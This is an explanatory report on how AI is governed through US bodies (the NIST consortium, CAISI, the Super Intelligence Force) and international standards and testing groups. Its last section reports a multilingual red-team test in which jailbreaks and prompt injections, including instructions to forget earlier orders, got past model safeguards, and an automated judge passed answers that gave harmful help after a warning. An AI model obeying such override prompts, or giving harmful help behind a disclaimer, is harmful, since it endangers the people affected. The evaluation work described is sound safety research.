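# Governing AGI development through a federal coordinating body and an international standards group

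## How a national body and an international group make a shared standard

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most intellectual work. Definitions differ, and existing public bodies mostly deal with frontier models, which are easier to identify. These are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time.

One way to govern AGI would be to connect a federal coordinating body with an international group. A federal coordinating body is a unit of national government that aligns agencies, companies and outside groups on AI. An international group is any body in which representatives of several states agree on AI standards, tests or texts. National delegates connect the two by representing a state or its national standards body in the international group. Much of the work concerns standards and evaluations. A standard is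 an agreed document that sets terms, methods or requirements. It is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves.

As of late 2026, no single system links a national coordinating body to an international standards group. The closest existing bodies have separate members and mandates. In the United States, they are the AI Consortium, a standing group of organisations that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) convenes for technical work; NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models; and the new Super Intelligence Force. Internationally, the closest is SC 42, the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A network of government testing institutes, a UN dialogue and a US-China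 dialogue operate alongside it.

People disagree about whether to merge these bodies. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have called for a central regulator like the International Atomic Energy Agency. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) favors keeping them separate, because one body can fail without stopping the others and none could master the whole subject alone. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, covers 49 proposals for new bodies, but for now a shared standard has to go through the existing ones.

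### A severity scale, from draft to law

A standard could grade AI incidents from level 1 (minor) to level 5 (catastrophic). *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), written for the OECD, defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to harm. The harm may be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment.

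Small choices of wording in such a scale can have large effects. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested criteria under which a rating of 4 or 5 helps decide whether an incident calls for an international response. In one of their ten cases, the Grok model produced about 6,700 non-consensual deepfake images an hour at the peak. They rated the whole pattern 4 or 5, though a single image might rate 2 or 3. A sentence in the standard on whether to grade linked events together would therefore determine whether the case reaches the threshold. The researchers wrote the criteria and assigned the ratings themselves, but any scale with a threshold is sensitive to wording in this way.

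The scale is hypothetical, but a related draft standard, ISO/IEC 25870, is already going through the process the scale would follow. The draft lists the data that an AI incident report should contain.

Companies and researchers in the NIST consortium could write the first version of the standard, and NIST could pass it on through its "zero drafts" pilot. In the pilot, NIST asks outsiders to suggest topics, selects some, publishes a concept paper, writes a draft, revises it through rounds of comment and submits it to a standards organisation as a proposal. The first draft, on documentation for models and datasets, came out in July 2026. The other pilot topic is testing, so a severity scale would have to be added as a separate topic.

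A company can change the scale by suggesting the topic, supplying wording or objecting to a threshold. The agency has more influence, since it chooses the topic, sets the scope and decides which comments to accept. The scope alone could exclude whole classes of harm. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, offers a working definition of incidents from misuse or malfunction and adds that the harms may be limited, for example to national security and public safety. Under that limit, the scale would not cover a hiring system that discriminates, although the OECD definition plainly covers a breach of rights.

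ISO and IEC work through national standards bodies, which are government bodies in some countries and independent ones in others, according to *Small Yards, Big Tents* (Kerry, 2024). The American member of ISO is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), an independent nonprofit, so NIST cannot submit the draft to ISO as the American member. The US government takes part mainly as a convenor and one stakeholder among many. In China, a state agency leads, ministries organise the work in their own sectors, and companies do most of the drafting under them.

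Each national body consults at home, usually through a "mirror" committee of experts, before its delegates speak at international meetings. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body, lists ISO/IEC 25870 under a committee on foundational standards. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence — Common reporting framework for AI incidents*, a consultation page of the British standards body, invited comments on the proposal. A company that lost an argument with NIST can therefore raise it again in the national committee, and a multinational may be able to raise it in several countries. An American agency has to persuade the other participants at this stage, while a Chinese ministry can direct them.

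Much of the substance of ISO/IEC 25870 was in place in an OECD text before any delegate to SC 42, the international committee, saw it. More than 60 experts, including people from IBM and Microsoft, worked on that text, and the co-chairs included officials from NIST and the European Commission. The work was multi-stakeholder, meaning that companies, researchers and civil society took part as well as governments. The OECD secretariat collected 88 candidate criteria from four existing schemes. It kept those that appeared in at least three of the four, plus some essential extras, which left 29, seven of them mandatory. The Global Partnership on AI, with 44 member countries, approved the result in December 2024.

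In spring 2025 the OECD asked SC 42 to turn the text into an international standard. Garris, the project editor, sets out the remaining steps in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*: from working draft to committee draft, draft international standard, final draft and publication, with a target of October 2027. National delegates can propose changes along the way and vote at the formal stages, under rules described in a section below. The aim is consensus, which means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, but not necessarily unanimity.

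Garris counts 36 data elements in the ISO/IEC working draft, up from 29. The draft also uses a wider definition. The OECD separates an incident, which led to harm, from a hazard, which plausibly could, while the ISO/IEC draft covers any event that "results or can result in harm", including near misses. With a wider definition, delegates would have to decide whether the severity scale grades actual or potential harm. Gomez and colleagues rated an exposed database on a platform for AI agents at 2 or 3 for the harm done and at 4 or 5 for the harm an attacker could have done. A delegate who got the scale to grade potential harm would raise that case by about two levels without changing how any level is described. The ISO/IEC draft's guiding principle is to stay compatible with the OECD framework, which limits such changes and favours the people who settled the earlier text over delegates who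 arrive later.

A published international standard is not binding, and national and regional bodies decide whether to adopt it. Kerry notes that European bodies often adopt ISO/IEC texts, sometimes with modifications. In 2024 they adopted ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, a year after its international publication. The EU's AI Act also gives the European Commission a limited power to write its own "common specifications" in place of standards it finds inadequate, so the Commission could change the scale after the delegates have finished.

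A company or government that dislikes the SC 42 version can also back a rival standard. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026), from the European standards organisation ETSI, is a specification for sharing information on AI incidents. Its companion part uses a record format based on the same OECD work.

A legislature can make the scale binding by citing it in a statute, and an agency can do so by writing it into a contract. Either can change the scale's effect without changing its text by choosing the level at which a duty starts. One government might require a report at level 3 and another only at level 5, while a purchasing agency might insist on level 2. Companies can lobby over that number, and the delegates no longer have a formal role in the decision. ISO/IEC 25870 similarly leaves open, on purpose, which incidents require a report, who must make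 it and who should receive it.

Existing laws define harm in very different ways. California's SB 53, a law on frontier models, includes thresholds of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The EU AI Act refers to "serious harm to a person's health", and Gomez and colleagues object that developers have no measurable test for this. With a shared scale, both legislatures could use the same units and still set different thresholds.

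### The delegate's two negotiations

A delegate in the committee has to satisfy both foreign counterparts and the companies, agencies and legislators at home. The standard account of this position is the political scientist Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), which splits a negotiation into two levels. At Level I, the negotiators bargain with one another and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each negotiator's constituents decide whether to accept it. Putnam calls this decision ratification, which for him includes a vote in the US Senate and also the consent of any agency or interest group whose cooperation the agreement needs.

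His central concept is the win-set, the set of all Level I agreements that would gain the necessary support at home in a yes-or-no vote. Negotiators can reach a lasting agreement only where their win-sets overlap.

Suppose the United States, the EU and China are negotiating how strict the severity scale should be, from 0, where hardly any incidents reach the top levels, to 10, where a great many do. To use invented numbers, the US delegate can win approval at home for anything from 2 to 5, the EU delegate for 4 to 8 and the Chinese delegate for 3 to 6. Each party has a veto, so any scale they agree on must fall between 4, the highest of their minimums, and 5, the lowest of their maximums.

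| US range | EU range | Chinese range | Possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 4 to 8 | 3 to 6 | 4 to 5 |
| 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 | 3 to 6 | 4 |
| 2 to 3 | 4 to 8 | 3 to 6 | none |
| 2 to 4 | 5 to 8 | 3 to 6 | none |

If opposition in Congress lowers the American maximum to 4, agreement moves to 4. The EU delegate, who might have held out for 5, must now accept 4 or get no deal, so the American delegate gains from having less room to concede. If the maximum falls to 3, the three cannot agree. A tighter mandate can therefore strengthen a delegate or prevent a deal, and here the difference is one point on the scale. As the last row shows, the EU could raise its minimum to 5 and still get an agreement at 5 with the original American range, but if both sides tighten at once, their ranges no longer overlap. China's limits make no difference in any row, because an American or European limit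 always binds first. They would matter if the talks broke up, because in the third row the United States and China could still settle on 3 without the EU.

Putnam credits the bargaining half of this lesson to the economist Thomas Schelling and illustrates it with the Panama Canal treaty. The US Secretary of State warned the Panamanians that any text would have to satisfy 67 senators. Outsiders can't easily check such warnings, and delegates have good reason to exaggerate them. A weak position at home also leads partners to offer less if they fear what Putnam calls involuntary defection, in which a negotiator breaks a promise because they could not deliver it. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, for example, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule, the American Selling Price, but Congress then refused.

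Disagreement within a country can also make an international deal easier to reach. At the Bonn summit of 1978, West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus and the United States promised to lift controls on domestic oil prices. Putnam argues that a faction within each government already wanted the policy but could not get it adopted without foreign pressure. By the same logic, an American company that favours a strict severity scale might welcome a European delegate who insists on one.

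Putnam's model fits standards less closely than treaties. It assumes that constituents can only accept or reject the text, since any amendment reopens the talks, but governments can adopt an ISO/IEC standard with changes or ignore it. The three-way veto is also a simplification, because the EU's member states take part in SC 42 through their own standards bodies, and a country can lose a vote. A delegate who loses a vote may still be able to keep the standard out of the law at home.

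## The US consortium, testing centre and Super Intelligence Force

An American position on an AI standard could start in NIST's AI Consortium or in its testing centre, CAISI. Since October 2026, it could also start in the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force responsible for coordinating policy across the government. The companies take part in all of this by choice.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" on websites and in reports and policy documents. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026), the new term takes over the existing statutory definition of AI until the president or Congress changes it. For now, "super intelligence" in a federal document can cover a spam filter as well as a frontier model, and it does not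 mean AGI. The order also asked for draft legislation on the definition by late November.

### The NIST consortium

NIST announced the consortium in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and brought in more than 280 organisations. Work began in January 2024. On 29 May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the name, widened the remit and invited new members. MeriTalk reported that existing members included state and local governments, nonprofits and large companies such as Microsoft, Google and OpenAI.

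Any organisation with something technical to contribute can apply to join the consortium, including a foreign one, but individuals cannot. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the applicant sends a letter of interest and NIST screens it. NIST selects from the complete letters in the order they arrive. A successful applicant signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and an outside party. The contract must name everyone who will take part, even occasionally, and anyone added later must wait for NIST to return a signed amendment naming them before participating.

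NIST expects members to contribute in kind, with expertise in fields from measurement and security to psychometrics and economics, along with models, data or products, infrastructure for projects and meeting space. It does not promise to use what they contribute. NIST chose some of the focus areas to fit "current domestic priorities" and can change the consortium's activities when the government's priorities change. Any research on national security would take place in separate groups, and PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* notes that NIST alone would decide who joins them.

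The contract also limits what members can say in public about the consortium. They may repost NIST's announcements and use one fixed statement, which describes the collaboration and says that NIST endorses no product. NIST reviews opinion articles before they are published. On a plain reading of these terms, a nonprofit that thought a draft standard was flawed would need clearance before writing about the dispute. Outsiders will therefore have trouble finding out what the members disagreed about, even though the membership is broad.

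Six task groups carry out the work. Five cover draft standards for testing, templates for documenting models and datasets, data labelling for a NIST programme on AI risks, gaps in the science of evaluation, and chemical and biological security. The sixth works with IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, on faults in language models that analysts might use.

The testing group writes drafts for the zero-drafts pilot, and NIST wants each one to be as thorough as possible. After NIST submits a draft, a private standards organisation handles it under its own rules, and the organisation's members can amend or drop it. NIST's staff can argue for the text there but no longer decide what goes into it. Their main advantage is probably the draft, since people who receive a complete document tend to argue about its clauses and leave its structure alone.

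A testing standard would have to settle awkward practical questions, such as how to test an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps without human prompting. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story published by La Nación, AI evaluation researcher Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that has to book a flight. Older tests check whether the final booking is correct. But an agent can make a serious mistake on the way and still get the booking right, so the tester has to look at every step. No standard process for this exists yet. A standard that required a record of every step would catch more errors than one that looked only at results, but it would cost developers more to follow, so they have a good reason to join the group that writes it.

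Under its new remit, the consortium dropped safety from its name and added promotion of the industry to its work. Members now work on innovation, adoption, AI-enabled science and the use of AI systems developed in the United States. FedScoop saw this as part of a "trend away from safety". That fairly describes the stated aims, but the work has changed less. NIST restarted the old consortium's chemical and biological security group, and the new consortium also has groups on risk, bias and testing.

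The bigger difficulty is that the consortium is meant to promote American AI while also drafting the tests that American AI would face. When a draft reaches an international committee, delegates from other countries could reasonably question whether it is neutral, and NIST would have to rely on the quality of the draft to persuade them.

### The testing centre

CAISI deals with far fewer companies than the consortium does but sees much more of their products. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By October the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most documents about it use the older name.

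According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers give CAISI access to a model before release, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Safeguards make a model refuse certain requests, such as one for help with a cyberattack, so testing without them can show what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals. CAISI can test the model again after release and carry out other research on it. Some testing can happen in classified settings, and experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security.

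By May CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. That count is a poor measure of how thorough the tests were. In June, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. These had been the public's main way of finding out how thorough the tests were. The Commerce Department had already removed the part of its website that described the three new agreements in May. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

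Transformer points out that the published safety documentation for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models lists several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), but none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found problems and reported them privately, but outsiders can't tell.

CAISI cannot make a developer submit a model, fix a fault or delay a release. Companies and other federal offices have no legal duty to act on its findings, and NIST says it hopes for "voluntary product improvements". The wider government has stronger powers, and in 2026 it used them with little input from CAISI when it imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable and delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it.

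The Commerce Department, which includes NIST, formally made the decision on the Anthropic models. Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest among people with access to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, then-chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, apparently with little effect on the decision. So the government was able to stop a model, but the office with the technical evidence had no settled role in that decision.

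The White House's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up another testing arrangement alongside CAISI. It creates a voluntary framework for frontier models and provides for work with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find and patch software vulnerabilities. The leading agencies are the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, they are to develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA will use to decide whether a model counts as a frontier model. Developers can ask in advance how the NSA is likely to classify a model still in development.

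Keeping the threshold secret may stop companies from designing a model to score just below it, but it also prevents any standards committee from examining or adopting it. The order, as quoted by Eastern Mirror, disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The treatment of GPT-5.6 suggests that developers may still face something close to preclearance, without published criteria for passing.

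CAISI's budget was $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the previous two years. The Associated Press puts that at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer puts it closer to one-sixth and reports that CAISI has less than a third of the staff. Its leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST became acting director.

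Congress has been considering a House bill, H.R. 9363, that would make CAISI more secure by writing it into law and giving it $20 million a year. In July, FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, believes the centre will eventually need about $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount in committee but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told him that CAISI could use more money, partly because the people who can test frontier models earn much more in private companies.

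Federal purchasing could give CAISI some indirect influence over developers. In March 2026, CAISI reached an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying. Smith (2026) reported in *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation* that CAISI will help agencies measure AI tools before and after deployment. A company that wants federal customers would have a reason to do well on those measures. But the work centres on USAi, a shared platform where agencies try out AI tools, so it would put little pressure on a developer that doesn't need government sales.

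In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. On 8 November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously.

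Critics of the change fear that political staff could soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others expect it to bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. The export-control decision lends some support to the second view, since CAISI's tests had so little influence partly because it was distant from the White House. But CAISI no longer publishes its reports. If it did, anyone could compare them with the decisions that followed, and a White House office would find it much harder to tone them down unnoticed.

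### The Accord and the Force

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) lists internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board among the accord's terms. The accord also provides for regular meetings on standards.

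The layers resemble a listed company's checks on its accounts. Managers run internal controls, an outside firm examines them, and a committee of directors deals with the auditor so that managers do not supervise their own inspection. However, the law requires the company audit and a regulator can inspect the auditor, while the accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). By early November, his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

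The value of the outside audit depends on who picks the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still depend entirely on tests the companies produce or assessors they select. An auditor who relies on the developer for access and the next contract has a reason to be lenient. Board committees don't remove that problem, because the directors also work for the company.

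Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. According to Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton*, the force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, who was then Wiles.

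According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the Force is supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The Wall Street Journal named two outsiders as participants, Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Participants are more likely than groups that are only consulted to see the text while it can still change. The choice of leaders may also affect which risks get attention. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that Clayton and Michael's roles reflect a view of model safety as a national security matter, at the expense of privacy, civil rights and consumer protection.

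The Force has 120 days to report, until about 1 February 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its subjects include cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the effects of excessive regulation. The charter also raises the question of whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards. Any such duty needs a threshold, and an agreed severity scale for incidents would help set it.

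A general duty to report fits poorly with the rest of the charter. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* relays a Wall Street Journal account in which officials said the Force would leave industry as the main manager of risk. The Force is also meant to look for ways to improve the federal response under existing authorities. Such a duty would probably need a new law, so the Force could recommend something its sponsors would rather not ask Congress for.

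Kupor said in a television interview on 12 October that the Force was considering how the government could check companies' safety claims for itself, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that independent auditors might report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance and take enforcement action. This would go further than the accord, under which the government has announced no checks of its own.

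By early November the White House had said that Trump had formally established the Force. He had also asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a separate report on risks. Sacks, a venture capitalist, co-chairs that council and so has a part in both reviews.

### Whether they make one coordinating body

The consortium and CAISI are both part of NIST, but the connections are otherwise loose. CAISI mostly evaluates commercial products, which the consortium does not do. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but are not among the five developers with testing agreements. Press reports name nobody from NIST as a member of the Force, although their lists are incomplete.

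Suppose CAISI finds, a week before release, that a model can break into a hospital's network without human help. It can tell the developer, who may not fix the problem, and brief other agencies through TRAINS. There is no agreed next step after that. The NSA may have its own classification of the model. The Commerce Department could impose export controls if persuaded. The developer's auditor might find the same fault and report it to the developer's board, but the accord could not force the auditor or the board to tell CAISI.

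The consortium could turn the finding into a standard test so that every developer checked for the same ability. NIST would have to put the topic on the agenda, and CAISI would have to share enough of its method, some of which might be classified. Neither is guaranteed. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, told the Associated Press that the purpose of government testing is unclear if the largest companies set up their own evaluation systems or hire outside evaluators.

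The Force comes closest to being a coordinator, since coordination is its stated purpose, but it is temporary. The president can extend it past 120 days or give its functions to an agency, and a transfer could produce the single body that the United States lacks. For now, other governments have to deal with several American offices. CAISI takes part in the International Network of government testing institutes, ANSI holds the American membership of ISO, and the White House handles talks between leaders. These offices could give different answers to the same question about a threshold. Companies that want a US-led international standards body would also need to know which office would lead it.

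### The argument over voluntary coordination

Voluntary agreements are quick to make and easy to revise. CAISI carried out more than 40 evaluations without a statute of its own, and NIST worded the agreements loosely so that testing could keep up with the technology. H.R. 9363 would mostly give legal standing to an office that already exists, yet by July it had only cleared a House committee. A regulator with power over releases would presumably take longer to set up. But officials can undo voluntary arrangements just as quickly as they make them, as they did when they ended CAISI's publications.

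Companies also have knowledge that the government lacks, because they build the models and see how people use them, and they can outbid any agency for staff. The British institute, AISI, shows that a government can narrow this gap by spending more. Like CAISI, AISI has no direct regulatory powers, but Transformer describes it as more successful than CAISI at finding vulnerabilities and more influential within its own government. This suggests that a lack of legal power is not the only cause of CAISI's weakness. More money and a better connection to decision-makers might help CAISI considerably even if cooperation stayed voluntary.

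Legal compulsion might also make companies less cooperative. They now voluntarily give generous access, handing over unreleased models with safeguards removed. If they had to submit models by law, they might provide only the minimum required. That seems plausible, but it is a prediction, and under a voluntary system a developer can reduce access whenever a test becomes inconvenient.

The Associated Press offers a comparison with car safety, where government researchers crash cars, publish the data and prescribe national standards. An AI agent is harder to test because it can behave differently from one task to the next and its developer can change it after the test. These differences make the crash test difficult to copy, but they are a much weaker reason for keeping the results private.

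In Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Clayton argues that the United States promoted aviation and safety at the same time, and that the SEC promoted investment while protecting investors. Both comparisons count against a purely voluntary system, because American airliners need certification before they carry passengers and listed companies must publish audited accounts. If the Force followed these models, it would recommend at least some binding rules.

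Critics also worry about the industry's influence over the people who oversee it. According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael was chief business officer at Uber. In the consortium, companies help to write tests for their own products. Defenders can reply that people without industry experience would be easier to mislead, and that the consortium also includes nonprofits and local governments. They can also point to Kupor's statement that officials are "not just going to sit around and wait" for the companies' assurances.

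The export controls on Anthropic's models may not be better evidence of independence, even though they hurt a leading American developer. Business leaders were among those trying to influence that decision, and Transformer reports that the administration's hostility to Anthropic had already played a part in Burns's removal. A government can be tough on one company and still defer to the industry. Published criteria, applied to every developer, would make it easier to tell whether such decisions are independent.

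Clayton responds to the lack of sanctions by arguing that consumer-protection and product-liability laws already cover harm from AI. This is partly persuasive, because companies do fear lawsuits. But liability mostly applies after the damage, and a plaintiff has to show what was wrong with the product. A CAISI report could help with that if it were public. For a catastrophic accident, compensation is a poor substitute for prevention, and the developer might not have enough money to pay it. Audit requirements with penalties would act earlier, but they need legislation.

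The objection that these bodies depend on one administration is harder to answer. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. The Biden administration set up both the consortium and the testing centre, and its successor renamed them, rewrote the consortium's remit and renegotiated the testing agreements. Senator Mark Warner said of the June order that the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled in its first year".

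CAISI continued to test frontier models after the change of president, and existing consortium members could keep their places by signing an amendment. H.R. 9363 would make CAISI's position more secure, but whether it could publish freely or require a developer to cooperate would depend on what else Congress wrote into the law. In the meantime, a foreign government that relies on CAISI's tests must allow for the possibility that the next administration will change the testers or that the current one will withhold the results.

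## Ten governments testing AI models together

Governments that do not want to depend on American tests can run their own, and since November 2024 they have also been able to compare methods through what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each takes part through an AI safety institute or another office with a government mandate. The United States takes part through CAISI. France is also represented through the EU.

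The members first called the group the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They dropped "safety" from the name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, about six months before NIST's consortium did the same. The UK government press release *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The minister it quotes talks mainly about trust and adoption.

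At the same meeting, Britain became the Network's coordinator. The press release does not mention any power over the other members, but the British institute, UK AISI, took charge of turning the discussions into written guidance during 2026.

### How the members agree

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points that the members agreed on in San Diego. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, publish enough detail for others to repeat it, report each test separately, state how uncertain the results are and check them for mistakes. They should also match the test conditions to the purpose, write headline findings that a policymaker can follow, and consider different languages and cultures.

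Few evaluators would object to any of this. The participants listed harder questions as open, including how much to publish about a dangerous capability, how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it, and whether a test should start from a theory of how the model could cause harm. They also did not agree on how flexible a template for reports should be. UK AISI's account mentions no vote or quota. If the members write down only what nobody opposes, any one of them can keep a point out of the agreed text by opposing it.

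Individual institutes then took up some of the open questions. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems. Canada's argued for openness about methods, with exceptions for sensitive material such as test data on chemical weapons. France's advised evaluators with little money to start by asking which decision their work will inform. This approach lets the Network circulate an answer with the backing of only one institute, before ten governments have agreed on one.

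The members met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed their first joint guidance, the Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They wrote it for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not build. Evaluators often adjust their prompts until a model performs as well as it can, and a score reported on the same questions will be too high. The guidance tells them to split the questions into three separate sets. With 100 questions, an evaluator might explore with 3, adjust the prompts on 75 and report the score on the remaining 22.

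The guidance covers only computer-graded tests, mostly of capability. It leaves out tests of safeguards and AI agents, studies of whether a model helps people do harmful things, and the interpretation of results. So the ten members have agreed on how to run one kind of test, but not on what scores should cause concern. The two joint exercises described below tested safeguards and agents, so both fall largely outside the Network's guidance. The members plan to address agents next.

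The Network's guidance is not binding. It uses "should" throughout and does not require members to test models or developers to supply them. It could gain some force through other rules. The guidance notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and an official deciding whether a developer had met that requirement could reasonably consult the Network's text.

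The United States has influenced the Network's guidance through its own guide to evaluation, NIST AI 800-2. The Network took its three principles for designing a test from that guide and refers readers to it for details at almost every step. A country that has already written its own guidance can apparently do a good deal to shape the common one, even if it takes little part in the shared testing.

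### Two models in ten languages

In the months before February 2025, institutes ran the Network's largest published test of safeguards, checking whether the safeguards work equally well in different languages. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as leaders, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea as other participants. The United States is the only Network member not listed.

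*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The institutes tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, two models whose weights anyone can download. Neither was near the frontier when the report came out. The report labels them Model A and Model B but doesn't identify which is which.

The English test set had 699 prompts in five categories: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. A jailbreak is an attempt to bypass a model's safeguards. Most of those in the test were prompt injections, which add an instruction meant to override earlier ones. The institutes produced more than 6,000 translations of the prompts in nine other languages, some by hand and some by machine, and native speakers checked them.

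Singapore ran the prompts through both models on Moonshot, its open-source testing platform. A third model, the "judge", then labeled each answer as acceptable or unacceptable and marked whether it was a refusal. An acceptable answer is safe and relevant and does not enable harm, so a model can pass without refusing, for example by explaining the law. Speakers of each language also graded the answers, and their grades overrode the judge's where the two differed.

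On average, people found 85.1% of Model A's answers acceptable and 73.7% of Model B's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, but within about 10 to 15 percentage points. Jailbreaks got past the safeguards most often, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model handled only about half of them acceptably. On privacy, both models scored lower in English than in their best other language, by about 8 points for Model A and about 14 for Model B.

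| Language | Institute that graded it | Judge and people disagreed | A result from that language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Japan | 18.9% | Injections succeeded 63.7% of the time on one model (26.3% in English) and 33% on the other (23%) |
| Telugu | Canada | 15.0% | One model answered in English more than 75% of the time |
| Mandarin | Australia | 10.6% | The models handled 65% and 67% of injections acceptably |
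| Farsi | Canada | 8.9% | 21 of 496 answers were unacceptable where the English answer was acceptable |
| French | France | 8.3% | Average gap with English of about 1 point, but 8 to 10 points worse on injections |
| Korean | South Korea | 6.7% | 98 injections worked only in Korean, 29 only in English |
| Kiswahili | Kenya | 5% or less | The two models differed by up to 31 points in a category |
| Cantonese | Canada | 5% or less | One model answered fully in English half the time |
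| Malay | Singapore | 5% or less | Instructions to forget earlier orders were notably successful |

The disagreement between the automated judge and people matters for any shared standard, because automated grading is much cheaper. In Japan's results, the judge marked 41 of one model's answers to 400 Japanese prompts unacceptable, while people marked the same 41 and another 40. The model scored about 90% with the automated grader and 80% with human ones, and all of the judge's errors made it look safer. If a standard set the pass mark at 85%, the model would pass under automated grading and fail under human grading.

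The judge's most common mistake was accepting answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. When a model was asked whether a lock of a named man's hair would work for a DNA test, it recommended legal advice but also explained that the hair needed its root and how to store it. The judge accepted the answer as factual, but the human grader rejected it because it seemed to endorse the test.

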